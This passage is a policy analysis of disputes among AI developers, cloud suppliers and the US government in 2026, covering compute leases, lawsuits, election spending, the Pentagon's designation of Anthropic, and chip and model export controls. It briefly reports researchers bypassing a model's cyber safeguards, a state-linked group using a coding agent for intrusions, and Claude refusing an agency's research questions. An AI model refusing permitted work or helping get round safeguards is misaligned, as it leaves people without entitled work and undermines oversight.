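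A supplier can also harm a customer without cutting it off. Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to compute. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which an ordinary competitor would have to guess, and they could use this information when deciding who gets scarce chips.

Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on ordinary matters. Neither Google nor Amazon can therefore replace Anthropic's management, though either could use its position as a supplier to cause the company problems.

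In May 2026 Anthropic was short of compute and had annoyed customers by limiting their use of Claude. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX offered to lease it all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, at the time, and the market researcher Ben Pouladian described the deal as a partnership between companies with a common enemy.

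Musk soon wrote that SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, a condition that Fortune (2026) could not find in the press release. SpaceX's prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but Gizmodo points out that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk then described an even looser arrangement, with a base term of 180 days, after which the 90-day notice applies. A company can't plan a three-year training programme around so short a commitment. SpaceX did not take back the compute, and by October the two companies had signed further agreements that raised the monthly payment to two and a half times the original sum.

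OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft has invested in it since 2019, and Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the total at more than $100 billion. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would also invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. Microsoft thus backs both OpenAI and its main competitor, so it gains whichever wins more customers and has little reason to help either destroy the other.

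Oracle is more exposed because OpenAI is its largest cloud customer. If a dispute ended their arrangement, Oracle would need another tenant for the Abilene data centre, and OpenAI would have to move its computing elsewhere.

### Musk's lawsuits

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, arguing that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit and had enriched themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He also sought up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), though the Free Press Journal reports $150 billion. Either sum is about a sixth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time.

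If Musk had won everything he asked for, his competitor would have lost its leaders, its corporate structure and a great deal of money. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, a majority can expel a member. A lawsuit like this is probably the closest one American company can come to expelling another, though Musk needed to persuade a court rather than find allies.

Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026, when a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury deliberated for less than two hours. The law allowed him three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk announced an appeal and called the outcome a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt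 called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk has a point, because the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, but it did not rule on Savitt's accusation either.

Musk's companies have fought OpenAI in two other cases. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal trade secrets. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that xAI had failed to show this, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It was the second time the case had failed, and OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets a few days earlier.

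Apple and OpenAI had until then been co-defendants, because Musk had sued them together. In September 2026 Musk's company settled with Apple and continued against OpenAI alone. The judge refused OpenAI's request to see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). Apple went from co-defendant to plaintiff against OpenAI in a single summer, which is one reason to be careful about inferring an alliance from a shared lawsuit.

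### Rival political committees

OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders also backed opposite sides in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The political committee Leading the Future began in August 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million together with their venture capital firm, which owns part of OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The committee opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It backed candidates including Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, who wants federal law to stop states from regulating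 AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the committee's funding at $125 million by September.

Public First, which favours stricter rules, followed some months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm. Anthropic (2026) says the terms of both gifts forbid spending the money on anyone's election.

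Scripps News overstates Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funding when it reports that half of the group's $80 million came from the company. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) dates that total to June 30, and Anthropic made its second $20 million gift in July. Anthropic's share was therefore about a quarter on June 30 and about two-fifths after the second gift, not counting anything other donors gave in July.

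The two networks spent $50.7 million on the party primaries. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), $21.3 million of that was spent supporting or attacking Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future's network attacked him and Public First's supported him. He lost in June, and said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

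Both networks then pulled back in the general election. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still reported $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog has accused Leading the Future of breaking disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware.

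Most of its safe candidates won, and most of its risky ones lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that a committee closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina trying to save a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost. Voters were already turning against data centres and Democrats won nearly everywhere, so the results are weak evidence of which network had the better strategy. The money probably mattered most in the Bores primary, where it was enormous for a single district, but supporters and opponents both spent heavily there, and nobody can say how the race would have gone without that money.

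This is only partly a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, though people often describe it that way. OpenAI says Brockman donated as a private person, and Leading the Future says it has never received money from the company. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's non-profit arm, wrote to a reporter that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the committee. OpenAI confirms that its founders consulted him but says he has no current role.

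By autumn, Brockman had backed out of giving the committee another $25 million and called it a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). He had also signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, promising to work with independent auditors, while the committee he had helped fund campaigned against binding rules.

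Anthropic wants far more than voluntary audits. It has called for governments to have the power to fine developers and, as a last resort, to slow or block the release of a dangerous model. It also supported several state transparency laws of the kind Barr would override. The two networks therefore had a real policy disagreement, though neither was simply an extension of a company.

### Who decides how the military uses Claude

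Anthropic and the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagree about who sets the limits on a model after the government has bought access to it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

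Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials had previously used only for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation required contractors to remove Claude from their work for Hegseth's department. The government could have bought another company's model without taking either step.

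Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, under 1% of its $35 billion revenue in the year to September. The effect on its other customers matters more, because a defence contractor that uses Claude to write software may find it easier to stop using Claude altogether than to keep it out of military work alone. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has assessed that figure.

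Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in two courts. On August 27 Judge Lin, who had earlier ruled against xAI, found the designation under Title 10, the body of law on the armed forces, "illegal and baseless". She concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

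On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 procurement security law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The Title 10 provision requires a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have. The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as requiring only that a product could endanger national security, whatever its maker intended. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it also required hostile intent.

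The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but was concerned that the company could shape Claude's behaviour and that the model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved such problems, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

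A ruler who replaces soldiers with a company's AI faces a similar problem, because the ruler then depends on the company. The Pentagon's fear is partly reasonable, since no army wants a supplier that can veto its actions during a battle. But by that reasoning almost any AI developer could count as a risk, because every developer trains its model and most can update it. Anthropic made a related argument when it asked the full court to reconsider, saying that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

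On November 18 the government urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

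Two days after the government's filing, and one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, called Anthropic a supply chain risk on television. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two in the court's opinion, and the difference may be part of why the two sides can't settle.

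The department has still found it hard to do without Claude. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks had broken down. In May, Michael himself treated the company's Mythos model as a separate, government-wide matter because it is good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The appeals court's ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use Anthropic's products. The dispute would be much less heated if the government could easily replace Anthropic's products.

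### Staff who stay and staff who leave

The leaders of these companies also need to retain their employees. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

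OpenAI's board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its employees. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit believable, since they could leave without losing access to the compute they needed. The episode shows how an investor that also supplies a company's compute can decide a dispute there without having a vote.

Since then, OpenAI's employees have had some influence without leaving. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Lehane to explain the company's links to Leading the Future, according to Transformer. On June 1, OpenAI published a statement saying that no outside political group speaks for it. One researcher was pleased that staff could now show the statement to people in Congress.

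Other employees have given up on this approach. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged the risk from current models to be low.

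By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On October 8 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

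It is hard to judge whether worried staff should resign. Experienced researchers are scarce, so a company that lost many of them would slow down, and the public has more reason to believe a warning from someone who gave up a valuable job to make it. But people who leave can no longer object in meetings or refuse to sign a safety report. If only the most worried staff go, the company may end up with fewer internal critics and much the same research programme.

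So far the departures do not amount to a split. Coxon was one person at a company that had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The OpenAI employees' threat to quit in 2023 worked because nearly all of them joined it and shared one demand, Altman's return. People who worry about safety disagree about whether to stay, what to demand and which company is worse.

Anthropic has tried to provide for internal conflict in its corporate structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial claim through their special shares, elects directors who are meant to form a majority of the board. But Thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This protects the company from trustees who badly misjudge the staff, as OpenAI's directors did. It also means the trust can't stop a plan that both the founders and the employees want.

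### The government's other powers

Officials can also influence the companies through agencies other than the defence department. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

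The commission already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it didn't need a new AI law to open the inquiry. A company that promises safeguards it doesn't maintain may be deceiving its customers. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could be costly and could force changes to how it designs its models. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it lets officials see internal documents that the public and competitors can't.

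On October 4, Trump announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The choice of an intelligence official suggests that the White House sees frontier AI partly as a security matter. It is too early to tell how much authority, if any, the task force will have over the companies.

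In Svolik's terms, the government shares power with the companies. They have the compute and the staff, while the government has legal authority. It can ban a product from military work, demand documents or restrict exports, as it did for a time in the summer with Anthropic's most capable models, but it can't build a frontier model quickly without the companies. Unlike a dictator's allies, the companies can take the government to court and sometimes win.

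Parts of the government are pushing AI developers in different directions. The Pentagon wants fewer restrictions in the models it buys, while the trade commission is asking whether developers have enough safeguards. Anthropic faces pressure from both, and a change that satisfied one might well cause trouble with the other.

### Are there factions?

Calling some of these companies a faction should rest on evidence that they take the same side on several issues, including ones where their immediate interests differ. The disputes above are a small sample from which to judge.

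| Dispute | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's change from a non-profit | Musk | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Musk's suit against Apple and OpenAI | Musk's companies | OpenAI, and Apple until it settled |
| Trade secrets | xAI and, separately, Apple | OpenAI |
| Election spending on AI rules | Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Military use of Claude | Defence department | Anthropic |
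| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic, OpenAI |

OpenAI or its president has taken part in every dispute between companies, but the evidence for an alliance against it, centred on Musk and Anthropic, is limited to the Colossus lease and a common enemy. The large rent SpaceX receives explains the lease at least as well as any shared hostility to Altman, and Musk has kept the option of taking his chips back. He also spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, by the count of Miller and colleagues, while the Republican administration was trying to drive Anthropic out of defence work.

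Brockman and the investors behind Leading the Future look more like a faction, because they share a stake in OpenAI and a view of regulation, but the group was not very united. Brockman withdrew his second donation, OpenAI's staff objected to the committee, and Lehane said publicly that he disliked some of its tactics.

Other companies have ties to both sides. Microsoft was OpenAI's co-defendant, but it also invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls on the kind of chips Nvidia sells. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Musk both supported him, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

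The most consistent division is between OpenAI and Anthropic. They compete for the same customers, and their leaders funded opposing political networks. But their rivalry would split the industry into blocs only if other companies took sides, and the largest suppliers have mostly declined to do so.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the AI companies as a single group. It counts more than $180 million that the companies and their leaders have given to political organisations, including both Leading the Future's network and Public First's, and argues that a very small and wealthy faction is drowning out everyone else. The argument is persuasive about access, because hardly anyone outside the industry could have spent so much on a primary in Manhattan. But the two networks spent much of their money against each other, and Anthropic was asking for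 laws that would restrict its own products, so the argument is less persuasive about the companies' aims.

Alliances therefore seem to change with the issue, although a couple of years of disputes is limited evidence. Anthropic now buys compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Microsoft backs both Anthropic and OpenAI. Exclusive contracts could make alliances more stable. If a cloud company agreed to supply only one developer, its income would depend on that developer's success, giving it a reason to take the developer's side in court, in elections and in Washington.

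## How governments deny others chips and models

Whole countries lose access to frontier AI when a government forbids every company under its laws to supply them. A customer refused by a single company can still try another supplier. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually issues the order. Its legal power comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before certain goods, software and technology go abroad. The bureau decides which items and destinations need a licence, and exporters apply for one. They should expect a refusal if the bureau applies a "presumption of denial", but may get a licence under "case-by-case review".

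Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC uses American tools, so it may need American permission to supply a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut opponents off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples is the messaging system banks use for international payments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them.

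Each time the United States cuts off access to chips or models, it gives other countries more reason to stop depending on it. How quickly they can do so depends on what it has cut off. Building a chip industry takes many years, but a business can often switch to another AI model within days.

### Chip controls since 2022

The first sweeping US controls, on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips bound for China and the equipment for making them, so China could neither buy the best chips nor easily make its own. The original limit depended on both how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links and kept selling to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap and extended the licence requirement to many more countries through which chips might reach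 China. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, which Huawei now lacks.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept fairly free access to chips. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could get almost none. All other countries, including Poland, a NATO member, faced a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule also put model weights, or trained parameters, under export control for the first time. This control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

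Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and allies in the capped tier had protested. But the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion during that time about which parts still applied.

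Washington has since loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The best of them is Nvidia's H200, which is older than the chips American developers now install. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. Chinese orders may not delay American ones, and buyers must stop unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

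### The rules at the end of 2026

The bureau released its rule on foreign data centres on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It formally abolished the three tiers and added new requirements to the older licence requirements. The table combines the accounts of Morrison Foerster, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

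| Who wants advanced American AI chips | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China | A licence, with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
| Companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, anywhere | A licence |
| Buyers in the roughly 40 countries under the older rules | A licence |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, unless the company or its parent is American |
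| Buyers in the United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless only preapproved entities take part |
| Any data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies | A licence |
| Most other buyers, including those in Western Europe | No licence, but checks on the data centre's customers |

"Significant" compute means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 760 H100s more than ten years at 40% of their peak speed. So Chinese companies can still rent enough compute abroad to run smaller models, but not to train a frontier one. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. As written, it seems to let a company rent just under the limit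 at many unconnected sites, which would help it serve customers more than train models.

Enforcement depends on what suppliers know. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter must keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Exporters' records will give Washington a better view of who uses American chips, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

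Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users, have a large exemption. A social media company such as ByteDance could use the same chips to train a language model, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

It is also unclear whether the bureau has the authority it claims. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had backed a bill in Congress to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. In its announcement, the bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government.

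The Gulf states therefore have conditional access to chips. An Emirati company can get them without a separate licence if Washington has approved everyone involved, but Washington can withdraw its approval. This gives countries on such terms good reason to watch their data centres closely. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export system, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Individual arrangements give Washington more leverage than the three tiers did, since it can press one country without rewriting the terms for a hundred others, but they leave that country less sure of what it can buy next year.

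### The order of June 12

Chip controls work slowly, because a country that can't buy new chips still has its old ones. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could withdraw a model faster, in one evening.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

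At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use two of the company's models, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

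The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to repair or withdraw the model when officials asked. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the bypass had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws.

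Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence. The government let Fable 5 return with a better filter on the same model, which suggests the problem was limited. But Sacks says officials had wanted a repair from the start.

On June 26 a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The department ended the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The new filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

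Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and compute for government testing. Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 asking developers to volunteer their models for testing before release. After June 12, developers had reason to wonder what would happen if they declined. On June 26, at the government's request, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

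### Is using a model an export?

The bureau used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Officials don't have to publish a draft or invite comments, so they can act at once. They had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

This letter cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a cutoff that also covered countries such as Canada and Japan.

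It is harder to say whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that calling such use a release is a considerable stretch.

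The government could reply that distillation lets users extract some of the model's ability from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software, where an engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished product, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that product as a deemed export. Rozenshtein thinks the government could have a better argument if it targeted dangerous answers, since information needed to build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology. But the letter named the models, not particular answers.

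On June 23 an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, which ended a week later. The November rule did little to clarify the law on models. It deleted the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created, and its new controls on remote use concern chips. To cut off foreign users of another model, the US government would probably have to send another letter.

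The law also explains why the order singled out foreigners, even though an American criminal with the same bypass would have been just as dangerous. Export law doesn't cover sales from one American to another, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Officials used the power they had, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

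### What allies lost

The order treated Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom the same way as Russia. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had turned off the model while British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying it out, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. President Macron told a G7 meeting that the reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist". The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

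The European Union's cybersecurity agency also lost access. To get it back, Brussels had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). An insider company can therefore keep its promises to foreign customers only if its government allows it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no claim under their contracts, and that ordinary continuity plans did not cover the case. Such plans assume a supplier has failed and will try to recover, but Anthropic was working normally and could not lawfully restore the service.

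Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a kill switch deliberately aimed at them, since it may have reflected a real security concern. That is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that relies on a model has to plan for losing it, whatever the reason.

The practical damage was smaller than some of the reactions suggest. The order came from a single letter to one company and lasted 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have depended on it, and Anthropic's previous best public model still worked. An order covering every leading American model for several months would do far more harm. Washington has not issued one, but allies now know that it could, and that it might not warn them first.

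### Do the controls work?

The first security argument for such an order is the need to act quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. If officials believe attackers can get around the safeguards of a much stronger model, they can't wait months for a public consultation.

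Withholding a model also makes sense only if attackers can't get something as good elsewhere. In July 2026, British and American government testers published a comparison of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the leading closed models. On 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures show what an attacker would gain from a complete bypass, not from the partial one that Anthropic describes.

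A government could therefore still keep valuable capabilities from attackers by restricting a closed model. This advantage may not last long, since Kimi K3 could already complete the network attack some of the time and nobody can take back published weights. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but dropped most of the restrictions by 2000 because the software and knowledge had spread anyway.

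Critics argue that these orders help China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as available across borders. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

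These facts support only part of the argument. Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, so the order can only have helped it market the model. Most of the rise on OpenRouter must have had other causes, such as low prices, because it began well over a year before the order. The argument about trust is stronger. CEPA's *Mythos Danger* predicts that European and Asian customers will look for less erratic suppliers, and open-weight models attract them because no government can switch off a copy they already have.

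Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have pushed China to build cheaper models faster. Chinese models have stayed close, but the controls limit the supply of compute, where the American lead is very large, and nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) would keep export controls but not rely on chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers need fewer chips as algorithms improve and the grey market is growing faster than enforcement. It suggests adding limits on access to running models.

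Such limits would face the problem that arose in June unless governments first published criteria for using them. Anthropic, which accepts such powers in principle, asks for a transparent process set out in law, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to write one. Much of the disagreement is about how officials use the power, not whether they should have it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, asked how a government that wanted to sell AI chips to China could also bar Britain from American models. Officials would at least have had to answer him if they had published criteria.

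### China's own levers

China controls a different part of the supply chain. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, hard drives and factory machinery. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short of parts. That October it announced, and then suspended, broader rules that would have applied to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to foreign chips.

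Withholding magnets is a poorly targeted way to hurt AI companies. A shortage would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers at least as much as data centres, and it would not stop any model that is already running. The main use of withholding them is probably to discourage Washington from tightening its own controls. Other countries can build refineries, but this would take years.

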